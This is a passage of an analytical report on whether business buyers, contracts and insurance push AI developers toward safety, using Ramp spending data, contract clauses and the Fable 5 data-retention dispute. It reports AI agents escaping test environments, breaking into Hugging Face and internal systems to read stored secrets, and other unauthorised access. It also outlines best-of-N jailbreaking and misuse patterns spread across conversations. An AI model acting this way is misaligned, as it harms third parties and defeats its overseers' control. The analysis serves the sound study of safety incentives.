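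Routing services make switching even easier. They offer hundreds of models through a single connection, so a customer can change model by editing a setting. Few businesses use them so far. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), 5.8% of the firms that bought AI in June used such a service, and 96% of those also used OpenAI or Anthropic.

To switch models, a firm that has built a product on one has to rewrite and retest its instructions, because another model may respond differently to the same words. Agents, which carry out many steps on their own, are harder to move, since a small difference in one step can spoil the later ones and the firm has to retest the whole task. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that customers have built Claude Code so deeply into their compliance procedures and their systems for checking and releasing software that a change of model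 would not dislodge it.

Cloud contracts restrict switching less than they appear to, because a business that has promised to spend a fixed sum with Amazon can still choose between Claude and the GPT models. Habit may be a bigger obstacle. Ramp found that engineers preferred one model and the sales team another, so the company paid for both, and cancelling either would annoy the team that preferred it.

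In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes said Anthropic still needed to embed itself so deeply in its customers' work that switching would be almost impossible. For now, a business that objects to a developer's safety record can usually switch to another supplier.

### What the Ramp AI Index counts

Ramp turns its payment records into a monthly index of AI purchases. The index covered more than 70,000 US firms in June 2026 and, according to Ramp, now covers more than 85,000. A firm counts as a developer's customer in any month it pays that developer any amount, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a $20 million contract.

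The index misses free use, personal accounts and AI features inside other software. It therefore undercounts Google, which includes Gemini in its office software. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the figures on who pays don't reflect how heavily a firm uses the tools.

Ramp's customers are also unusual. Ramp describes them as faster-growing and keener on technology than the average American business, although software start-ups make up less than a tenth of them. They include a few giants such as Visa, but *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) notes that large corporations using other expense systems are missing. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's figure for firms paying for AI, 55.9% in September, with a representative US Census survey from the spring, in which 19.8% of firms said they had used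 AI in the previous two weeks. Payments and survey answers measure different things, but much of the gap probably comes from the kind of firm that chooses Ramp.

In June 2026 Ramp changed its method to capture more of what large firms spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes older figures hard to compare with newer ones. Under the old method, OpenAI's share of firms was 32.3% in April. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports a share of 39.5% in May, down 0.1 percentage points from April, so the new method must have raised the April figure by about seven points. The change may also have moved the date when Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Ramp had announced that this happened in April, but the May figures imply that OpenAI was still about a point ahead in April.

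### Before and after the July incident

OpenAI's admission on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face makes a rough natural experiment, because the news concerned one developer, broke on a known date and reached customers who could easily go elsewhere. If businesses punish safety failures that harm other people, OpenAI should have lost customers afterwards, or at least gained fewer than its rivals. These are the shares of firms on Ramp that paid each developer:

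| Month (2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | about 3.1% |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| August | 39.8%, later revised to 39.5% | 43.8%, later revised to 43.5% | 3.5% (revised) |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% | 4.1% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | 6.3% |

Businesses did not leave OpenAI in large numbers after the incident. Its share was 1.1 points higher in October than in June. Anthropic's share rose by 2.4 points over the same period, widening its lead from 2.9 points to 4.2. But the lead had already grown by 1.4 points in June alone, before the incident became public, which is about as much as it grew over the next four months.

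The incident could have had a smaller effect that these numbers don't show. Losing 1% of its customers would have lowered OpenAI's share by 0.4 percentage points, and Ramp revised the August figure by nearly that much. The estimated effect also depends on the comparison. OpenAI would have gained another 1.3 points if it had kept pace with Anthropic, so one could attribute the loss of about 3% of its customers to the incident. But OpenAI did better than it had in May and June, when its share fell slightly both months.

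A count of paying firms also doesn't capture a firm that moves nine-tenths of its work to Claude but keeps a few ChatGPT accounts. Ramp has some evidence on this from a smaller group of firms that use its product to track the cost of tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers measure and bill use. OpenAI's share of these firms' token spending fell from 44.2% in the week ending 25 September to 35.1% four weeks later, and during that time the public learned of a second escape by an OpenAI model. The drop is weak evidence that customers were punishing OpenAI, because its average price per token fell by 42% over the same period, against 16% at Anthropic, and its share of the tokens used fell by only three percentage points. Weekly figures are also erratic. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that over October as a whole, token spending grew by 2.1% at OpenAI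 and by 0.5% at Anthropic.

The incident is a flawed test of whether businesses switch suppliers, more because OpenAI's competitors reported similar failures than because the data are noisy. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment run by an outside company. Meta also reported a break-in by one of its models. A business that wanted to leave OpenAI because its models had hacked third parties would have found the same problem at the obvious alternative. Prices and other conditions also changed that summer, and firms on annual contracts may not have reached their renewal dates yet.

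Most of OpenAI's customers also had little to fear for themselves, because the models had attacked another company, Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But Axios also reported that OpenAI's technical report of 26 August revealed that its agents had broken into OpenAI's own internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials for a security monitoring tool. Customers might reasonably have wondered what else the agents could reach, yet OpenAI's share rose by 1.1 points in September, the first full month after that report.

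When Kitson asked in late August why OpenAI seemed to be regaining ground, Kharazian attributed it to developers liking OpenAI's latest products and to the high price and data storage rules of Anthropic's Fable model, and did not mention the break-in.

### SpaceXAI's growth after the Grok scandal

SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had a worse year for its reputation than either of the leaders, with the scandal over Grok's sexualised images and an F in the July edition of the *AI Safety Index*. Yet in October its share of firms on Ramp rose by 2.2 points, twice Anthropic's gain, to 6.3%.

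Kharazian attributes the growth to a good coding tool, a popular consumer agent and plentiful computing power, and compares it with Anthropic's rise. None of these three factors relates to safety. Grok's pictures do not harm a firm that buys a coding tool, except perhaps by embarrassing it.

The company may still have lost some business to the scandal earlier. Its share of firms on Ramp stayed below 2% in February, in the weeks after the worst publicity, and might have grown sooner if the company's reputation had been better. If so, the damage did not last the year. However, SpaceXAI remains small, and Ramp's data has the least coverage of large, cautious corporations, which might worry most about being associated with Grok.

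### Did Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon win it business?

Customers can also reward conduct they approve of. Under Ramp's old method, Anthropic's share of firms rose from 16.7% in December 2025 to 34.4% in April 2026. Anthropic publicly broke with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons on 27 February, midway through that rise.

Kharazian thought the backlash against OpenAI's military contract might be connected to the growth in demand for Claude. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* points out that demand grew even though Codex was cheaper than Claude Code and arguably better on some tests, and Anthropic was so short of computing power that it was turning customers away. Kharazian suggested that Claude might have become cool, and that buyers might be choosing it to signal who they were. After the backlash, a pop star and a US senator had both announced that they were using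 it.

The timing doesn't fit this theory well. Anthropic's share rose by 2.8 points in January, 4.9 in February, 6.3 in March and 3.8 in April. February's gain was then a record, and almost all of that month came before the break. Newspapers had been covering the dispute since late January, so it may have contributed a little. March was the first month in which every buyer could have known about Anthropic's stand. Its gain was the largest in points, but relative to the customers it already had, Anthropic grew by 25%, the same rate as in February. OpenAI's share hardly changed in March, at the height of the consumer boycott, and then fell by 2.9 points in April.

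Anthropic's products are a simpler explanation for the trend. Its share had been climbing since at least April 2025, when it was under 8%, and VentureBeat credits much of the growth to Claude Code. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was good enough at long tasks that agent traffic on OpenRouter, a routing service, tripled within a week. By February, agents were using more of OpenRouter's capacity than people were. Businesses were discovering what agents could do just as the Pentagon dispute peaked.

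Anthropic's stand certainly didn't drive many businesses away. In March the Defense Department designated the company a security risk. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) cites record growth that month to conclude that businesses "shrugged it off". Some buyers may well have chosen Claude because they approved of Anthropic's stand, particularly in small firms where the person who admired the company also made the purchases. The payment data can't distinguish these buyers from those who wanted a better coding tool.

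### What businesses say they want

Menlo Ventures summarizes its findings as "money follows capability". It estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in the idea that the company wins because its models are best.

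Capability alone does not explain which AI models businesses buy. Kharazian called Anthropic's Fable 5 the best AI model ever to reach the market, but Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month. It cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's leading model at the time. Ramp has an interest in this finding because it sells software for controlling such costs, but other sources agree that buyers have become price-conscious. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% said that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. It also quotes a chief executive who considered the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential".

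Two of buyers' worries concern safety in a broad sense, though both are about harm to the buyer. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that, in a survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms in the first half of 2026, 55% named reliability and false answers as a top difficulty and 53% named privacy and security. The question was about what makes adopting AI difficult, which isn't quite the same as what decides between two suppliers. A bank that worries about false answers may find that every model gives some.

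Buyers could in principle give safety more weight as models become harder to tell apart on quality. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models has shrunk so far that competition is moving to cost, reliability and usefulness in real work. This shift should benefit a developer that makes its agents more predictable, but probably not one that spends the same money on keeping its test models off other people's servers.

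### A few hundred buyers with most of the money

The businesses best placed to discipline AI developers are the few that spend the most. According to Kharazian, 1% of firms supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses on Ramp. About 48,000 firms in the index pay for AI, so the top 1% is fewer than 500 companies. The median firm in this group spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16 for the median of all paying firms.

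Sacra's summary of Anthropic's share prospectus gives a similar picture of the whole company. About 11,900 customers, each worth at least $100,000 a year, accounted for 74% of revenue in the year to September, and about 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, an increase that would hide many departures in the revenue figures.

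The shares of firms in the Ramp table are therefore a very poor guide to revenue. OpenAI could lose 2,000 small customers over an incident, enough to lower its share by more than two points, with little effect on its income. A dozen large customers could also take their work elsewhere without changing the table.

The largest customers may not have cut their spending right after the Hugging Face incident, though early figures suggested they did. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the top 1% had cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) offers several reasons, none of them about safety: engineers' summer holidays, price cuts at both companies, and employers steering staff towards cheaper models. Ramp also warned that late transactions might change the estimate, and they did. It first put August spending at $7,205 per employee,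 down from $7,976 in July, but now puts the August figure at $8,568.

In principle, such concentration could strengthen market discipline, because a few hundred companies can follow the news about their suppliers much more easily than millions of consumers can, and a developer would hear quickly if ten of them complained about the same thing. But the biggest spenders resemble one another. Kharazian describes them as largely technology, finance and technical-services firms backed by venture capital, and they rely on AI more heavily than anyone else. A developer that delayed a model for another two months of testing would delay their work. They would probably object together to a higher price or a worse coding model, but not to a risk borne by people outside these firms.

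Investors might persuade businesses to demand better safety testing from their AI suppliers. Kharazian suggests that venture capital firms spread the use of AI among the companies they own through top-down instructions and shared deals, and they could spread this demand in the same way. But some of these firms, such as Menlo, also own part of an AI developer, so they would be demanding that a company they partly own spend more or sell less.

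Large customers can also use their relationship with a supplier to get information instead of leaving, an option small customers lack. After the July incident, an analyst quoted by CIO Dive advised companies with close ties to OpenAI to ask it, as partners, for more details of how the agents had escaped, because the answers could help them protect themselves. The analyst also advised them to strengthen their own defences in the meantime.

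## What do business buyers demand, and what do contracts bind developers to do?

A company has the most influence over an AI developer before it signs a contract, while the developer is still competing for the sale. Several of the company's departments can question the developer at that stage, and most of them can stop the purchase.

### How a company buys AI

Suppose an airline wants a model to answer refund requests. The head of customer service proposes the purchase, and the airline's security team sends the developer a questionnaire on topics such as encryption, who can see the airline's data and how the developer would handle a break-in. Lewis Silkin, a British law firm, advises buyers to also ask AI suppliers where the training data came from, how long they keep customers' data, how they report incidents and whether they have AI insurance. If the answers are poor, the security team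 can reject the supplier.

Large developers receive the same questions from thousands of customers, so they offer certificates and auditors' reports instead of individual answers. The airline's lawyers and privacy officer then review the contract. They can block the purchase, for example if the contract's data terms would put the airline in breach of privacy law, but they can rarely change the terms because large model developers seldom negotiate, according to Lewis Silkin. OpenAI's Services Agreement voids any conditions a customer prints on its own purchase order. A customer big enough to get special terms can have them written into OpenAI's order form, which overrides the standard agreement.

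The airline then runs a pilot test. Customer service staff might run the model on a few hundred old refund requests and compare its answers with the right ones. The airline has good reason to be careful, because in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. A pilot test can reveal wrong answers, slow replies and high costs, but not whether the developer tested the model's ability to attack computer networks.

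If the pilot goes well, the finance or procurement department approves the price and the airline signs. The airline can ask for better terms at renewal, when the developer again risks losing the sale. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer can leave at any time by giving notice. An OpenAI customer that has promised a minimum payment generally owes the rest if it leaves early, unless it leaves because OpenAI broke the contract.

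Each person who can block the purchase is responsible for protecting the airline from a different harm: the security chief from leaks, the lawyers from lawsuits and the finance department from overspending. It is usually nobody's job to ask whether the developer's other models might harm people with no connection to the airline. A director could ask, but the process does not require anyone to.

### What the certificates cover

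The certificate business customers request most often is a SOC 2 report. For this report, an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing. A Type I report describes the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also tests whether they worked over several months. Anthropic offers Type II reports to customers' security, legal and procurement teams.

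A SOC 2 report is useful to a buyer worried about its own files. It covers the kind of controls OpenAI promises customers, such as encrypting stored data, recording requests for access to it, and limiting which employees can enter the systems that run its services. A developer could pass an audit of all these controls while testing a dangerous model in an environment it could escape from.

ISO 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, comes closer to the public's concerns. To be certified, a company must have a system for managing AI risks and must assess how its AI could affect individuals and society as well as customers. But the auditor certifies the management system, not the safety of any model, so two companies can both hold the certificate while accepting very different levels of risk. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, a year and a half before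 it disclosed the break-ins by its models.

### Three standard contracts compared

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud (2025), the division that sells Google's models to businesses, each publish standard terms. They are alike in most of the ways that matter to a buyer:

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Whose risk it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data use | No training on customer content unless the customer agrees | No training on customer content | Uses customer data only as its data addendum allows | Buyer's |
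| Retention | Misuse logs for up to 30 days by default; zero retention needs approval | Destroys customer content on request, apart from backups and legally required copies | Suspicious prompts for up to 30 days; invoiced customers exempt | Buyer's, though logs also help protect outsiders |
| Copyright indemnity | Covers the service and its output | Covers training data and output, for paid use | Covers training data and output, for listed paid services | Buyer's |
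| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | Developer's |
| Warranties | Service will match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | "As is" | Disclaimed as far as the law allows | Mostly developer's |
| Audit rights | Yearly security report; limited audits of data handling | Security reports; no audit right in the main terms | Security reports; some audits of data handling | Buyer's |
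| Notice of model changes | If an update materially reduces functionality | 30 days for new terms; none for model updates in the main terms | 12 months before ending a service or major function | Buyer's |
| Incident notice | "Without undue delay" if personal data leaks | Under its data addendum | Promptly, if customer data leaks | Buyer's, and people named in the data |
| Suspension | For broken rules, legal reasons or a security emergency | Also if costs rise materially or a vendor cuts Anthropic off | For misuse not corrected within 24 hours | Developer's and outsiders' |

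These protections are narrower than they look. In its data addendum, OpenAI (2025) promises to tell customers about leaks of personal data, but not about the theft of other information, such as a chemical formula. The addendum would have required OpenAI to tell customers that its models had broken into Hugging Face only if customers' personal data was involved.

An indemnity is a promise to pay if somebody else sues. The copyright indemnity spread quickly because customers feared that authors and artists would sue them for using AI-generated text and pictures. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google as already offering this protection when Anthropic added it near the end of 2023. Once some suppliers offered it, a company's lawyers had reason to object to a supplier that did not.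 Market pressure therefore changed a contract term, in this case one covering a risk to the buyer.

The indemnity has many exceptions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer loses the protection if, for example, it ignored OpenAI's filters, altered the output or should have known that the output infringed somebody's rights. Services still in testing have no indemnity. But the indemnity gives developers a financial reason to be careful about what they train on, because a model trained on pirated books could expose them to claims against thousands of customers at once.

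Data retention clauses are unusual because they set the buyer's interest against the public's. A bank wants the developer to keep no copy of its prompts, but without copies the developer will find it harder to spot a customer planning a cyberattack. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. The conflict between the two interests led to an open dispute with business customers in 2026.

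### Who pays for a $20 million loss?

Suppose the airline pays a developer $1 million a year, and a fault in the developer's service costs the airline $20 million. If the contract caps liability at the fees paid in the previous twelve months, the developer pays at most $1 million, or 5% of the loss, and the airline bears the rest. If the airline had signed up only three months before the fault, it would have paid $250,000 in fees, so the developer would pay at most 1.25% of the loss.

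The airline may recover even less, because OpenAI and Anthropic normally exclude liability for indirect losses such as lost profits. If $19.5 million of the loss were profits on cancelled bookings and $500,000 were direct costs, the airline could claim only the $500,000. It would also have to prove that the developer broke the contract, which is difficult when the developer has promised very little about the model's answers. Both companies make customers responsible for checking whether a model's output suits their purpose.

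The exceptions to the cap make a large difference:

| Cause of the $20 million loss | Most that OpenAI would owe | Most that Anthropic would owe |
|---|---|---|
| The model's wrong answers | $1 million, and probably nothing | $1 million, and probably nothing |
| A leak because the developer failed to follow its promised security measures | $1 million, which can include lost profits | $1 million, for direct losses only |
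| The same leak through gross negligence | $20 million | $1 million, for direct losses only |
| A copyright judgment that the indemnity covers | $20 million | $20 million |

If OpenAI breaks its security promises, the customer can claim lost profits that the contract would otherwise exclude, but the total still cannot exceed a year's fees. Only gross negligence (extreme carelessness), deliberate misconduct or an indemnity removes this cap. *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows the same exceptions in the January 2026 version of OpenAI's agreement. Anthropic exempts only its indemnities from its cap, although California law, which governs its contracts with American customers, does not let a company limit its liability for deliberately injuring someone.

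The cap weakens the developer's incentive to prevent such losses. A safeguard that lowered the chance of the $20 million loss from 2% to 1% a year would save the airline and the developer $200,000 a year between them on average, but the developer's share would be at most $10,000. If the safeguard cost $50,000, together they would gain from having it, but the contract alone would not make the developer pay for it.

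The risk of losing the airline may be a stronger incentive than the contract. If the developer earned a profit of $400,000 a year from the airline and expected to keep it for another five years, losing it would cost about $2 million, twice the cap. The safeguard would then save the developer up to another $20,000 a year on average, but the total of $30,000 is still less than the safeguard costs.

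A cap is defensible for several reasons. A developer cannot see everything a customer does with its model, and one fault could hit thousands of customers on the same day. If the airline's loss has a 2% chance of happening each year, covering it in full would add about $400,000 to the developer's $1 million price. The airline might prevent the loss more cheaply by having employees check large refunds. But this reasoning is weaker for a leak from the developer's own servers, which the airline can do nothing to prevent.

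Arbitration makes it harder for other customers to learn from such a case. OpenAI and Anthropic require customers to take most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. If the airline won its $1 million, other airlines might never hear about the fault, so the developer would be less likely to lose their business too.

### Does any clause reach inside the developer?

A developer that cut its safety testing from six weeks to one would not obviously break any of these contracts. None of the clauses in the table requires a minimum amount of testing, limits how capable a model may become, or sets conditions on the developer's internal use of a model. The ban on training with customer content restricts the data a developer can use, but its purpose is to protect the customer's secrets.

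Two broader promises might give customers a stronger claim. OpenAI guarantees that its services will substantially match their documentation, which it defines to include any similar material it publishes. A customer could argue that this covers system cards, and that OpenAI would therefore breach the contract if a model behaved much worse than its card described. Anthropic promises to obey the laws that apply to providing its services. A customer might argue that these include California's SB 53, and that violating Anthropic's safety framework would therefore also breach the contract. In either case, the customer would still have to show that the breach had cost it money, which would be difficult for a skipped safety test because customers usually lose no money from one.

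OpenAI's clause on model changes could work against safety. Customers can leave when an update materially reduces what the service does. A new safeguard that refused many requests could have that effect, but skipping a safety test would not. The security clause has a better-designed exit right, which lets customers leave if OpenAI significantly weakens the service's security. A similar right for safety testing would let a customer leave if OpenAI cut its testing from six weeks to one.

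The clauses that most protect people outside the contract bind the customer rather than the developer. Customers must follow the developer's usage policy, and OpenAI's customers also agree not to use the service in ways that violate other people's rights. Anthropic can ask a customer to prove its identity and explain how it uses Claude. Both companies can cut off a customer that breaks the rules. These terms may stop a fraudster from using a model, but the developer chooses whether to enforce them, and the fraudster's victims cannot force it to act. OpenAI's agreement explicitly gives no rights to anyone outside the contract.

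A liability cap does not bind people outside the contract, so a passer-by injured by a model can sue the developer for the full damage if the law recognises the claim. But the developer may be able to make its customer pay. Under OpenAI's agreement, a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models must cover third-party claims against OpenAI related to that product, without any cap. Anthropic's version is narrower, covering claims about the customer's data or the customer's violations of the rules. OpenAI offers US government buyers a version of its agreement without this duty, so the terms can change for a sufficiently important customer.

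Agents can cause more harm than systems that only write text, because they can also spend money and send messages. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make customers responsible for supervising its agents and for what the agents do on their behalf. According to ConductAtlas, Google extended its usage restrictions to AI agents in October, along with the customer's duty to cover claims if it breaks those restrictions. These terms encourage customers to supervise agents carefully, but they also reduce the developer's share of the cost when an agent goes wrong because of a fault only the developer could have found.

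### Why audits stop at the software vendor

Many companies buy AI as part of another product. An airline, for example, might use a software vendor's customer service program that sends each question to Claude or GPT. The airline has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the developer, but the airline has none with the developer. The vendor cannot give the airline a right to inspect the developer's offices or records unless the developer has granted the vendor that right, and the standard terms do not grant it.

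The same gap affects other promises. *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing*, a note to corporate buyers from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, warns that a vendor may guarantee that its own tool obeys the law but refuse to guarantee the same of the underlying model, and may also disclaim responsibility for the model's errors. The firm recommends that buyers at least get the vendor to agree to try in good faith to enforce any audit rights it has against the developer, or to pass on the reports the developer provides. This gives the airline roughly what a direct customer gets without negotiating.

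Developers have understandable reasons to resist inspections. Thousands of customers can't all send auditors, and an auditor could see other customers' data or trade secrets worth billions of dollars. Even a direct customer of OpenAI can audit it only where privacy law requires, and only to confirm that OpenAI handles personal data as promised. The customer can do this once a year at its own expense, and OpenAI may offer a summary of existing reports instead where the law allows.

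Regulators can give buyers more bargaining power. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to obtain broad rights of access, inspection and audit from technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A developer that wants this business cannot simply refuse. But the law is meant to keep financial services running, so an audit would concentrate on outages, security and data, not on whether an unreleased model could help build a weapon.

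### Asking for independent assessments

A shared assessment would avoid the expense of thousands of separate audits. In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), Lauren Kornutick, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, advises companies not to wait for national regulation. She suggests borrowing requirements from new state laws, for example by making an independent assessment part of how they approve suppliers. She says companies can also raise concerns directly with model developers or lobby for better laws.

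Some buyers already require their suppliers to hold certificates. Microsoft, for instance, has required ISO 42001 certification from suppliers that provide it with AI systems for sensitive uses. A requirement from such a large buyer gives a supplier a clear commercial reason to get certified, and the supplier can then show the certificate to every other customer at no extra cost. But the certificate covers only how a supplier manages its AI risks.

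A more useful demand would specify what the assessor must examine. The airline could refuse to buy a model unless an outside group with enough time and access had tested it for dangerous capabilities and could publish its conclusions. Large customers of OpenAI could ask to see the findings of its on-site assessors and make continued assessments a condition of renewal. OpenAI would then risk losing sales if it ended the assessments. The obstacle, again, is that customers would bear the burden while other people got most of the benefit.

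### Insurers' exclusions and the AIUC-1 standard

Insurance could give the airline a financial reason to make such demands. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, so the airline's policy might not cover the $19 million the developer doesn't pay. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related losses. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

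Insurers worry about the size of a single loss, but they worry more about many losses at once. They can cover thousands of houses because the houses rarely all burn down at the same time. If ten thousand companies use the same model, one fault could produce ten thousand claims. A company that finds its policy excludes AI losses has to bear the risk itself, use AI less, demand more from its supplier or buy special cover.

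Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI tool performs much worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. An insurer must measure the product's performance before setting a price for this cover, so it may learn more about the product than the customer does. But such a policy mainly protects the company using the AI from its own losses.

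AIUC-1 is a safety standard linked to insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched it in July 2025 for companies that sell AI agents. To earn a certificate, a company must meet requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society, and outsiders must repeatedly test whether they can make its agent misbehave. The start-up arranges insurance for certified agents. Buyers can ask for one certificate instead of writing their own tests, and an insurer loses money if certification is too lenient.

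The part of AIUC-1 on society is especially relevant to outsiders because it requires safeguards against using the agent for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A buyer that insists on AIUC-1 to protect itself from leaks and wrong answers therefore also gets these safeguards. This bundling avoids the main weakness of customer pressure, as long as the certificate does not become much more expensive or exclude the agents that buyers want most.

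Early adopters include UiPath, which sells office automation software, and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. ElevenLabs announced in early 2026 that it had obtained insurance for its voice agents based on the certification. A certificate helps these companies persuade cautious corporate buyers to trust a new kind of product. Their adoption shows that some sellers expect customers to value the standard, but a few announcements do not show how often buyers require it.

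The standard also applies only to the agent a customer buys, so a certificate would not cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An insurer that covered OpenAI itself would have more reason to ask about such tests. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would be small beside the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face, and an insurer with so little at stake would have limited reason to pay for a close inspection.

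## What happened when business customers rejected a safety measure?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its strongest model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Users of either version had to let Anthropic keep every prompt and reply for 30 days, even businesses that had agreements for zero data retention. Twelve weeks later, after complaints from business customers, Anthropic exempted eligible businesses and announced a different system.

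The condition changed nothing for consumers or for businesses without such an agreement. Businesses with one could keep it for older models but had to turn on data retention to use the new ones. On Microsoft's cloud, they had to set up a separate subscription to do this, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

### Why Anthropic wanted the logs

Under zero retention, automated filters check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic then discards the text. This works poorly against misuse in which each request looks harmless on its own. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then ask in another about remote access or what security tools can detect.

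Suppose that in a given month one account in 20 asks about software weaknesses, one in 20 about remote access and one in 20 about security tools. If the questions were unrelated, only one account in 8,000 would ask all three, so an account that did would deserve a closer look. A filter that checks each request separately would miss the connection. But a company's own security staff might ask all three for good reasons, so somebody may have to read the conversations to learn why the account asked.

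Anthropic also wanted to catch best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation had a 1 in 500 chance of working, an attacker who tried 500 of them would succeed about 63% of the time. Stored logs would contain hundreds of nearly identical prompts. Even under zero retention, Anthropic still keeps the results of its automated safety checks, so it might notice some of these attacks, but only if the checks flag the failed attempts.

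Some real attacks have been scattered in this way. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic documented in September. In it, an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Criminals have also used login details stolen from Anthropic's business customers, and this misuse is hard to detect without knowing how the account is normally used.

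By default, no Anthropic employee could read the logs, and only a small set of approved reviewers could open a conversation, for example after an automated system had flagged it. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required keeping it. Flagged content could stay for up to two years, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy*. For customers who bought Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's cloud, the logs stayed with Amazon or Google.

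### Microsoft's restriction and the June shutdown

Microsoft objected almost at once. Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge, that the company was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Microsoft was concerned that staff might accidentally give the model confidential information. The company, a major investor in Anthropic, kept offering Fable 5 to outside customers of its coding assistant and its cloud during the legal review, according to Republic World's *Microsoft Employees Face Limits on Claude Fable 5, Here's What's Behind It*.

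Anthropic later acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model that required data retention. Some work with legally privileged documents, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see them. A company that lets a new supplier store such data may also have to notify all its own customers and amend their contracts.

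The US government intervened before these objections could show up clearly in sales. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, with the cloud marketplaces to follow.

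The shutdown makes it very hard to measure how many customers the retention rule drove away. Fable 5's weak first month in Ramp's data may reflect the shutdown as well as the model's high price. If that month began at launch, the model was unavailable for more than half of it. The model also came back with a stricter filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often. OpenAI is a poor comparison for the same weeks because Washington had asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

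The shutdown also gave Anthropic a reason to keep monitoring. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defended the company's safeguards partly by citing the 30-day logs, which helped it study and stop jailbreaks. Anthropic admitted that the rule requiring these logs "carries real costs for us with customers". But if it had dropped the rule in July, it would have given up a protection it had just cited to the government.

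### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's retreat

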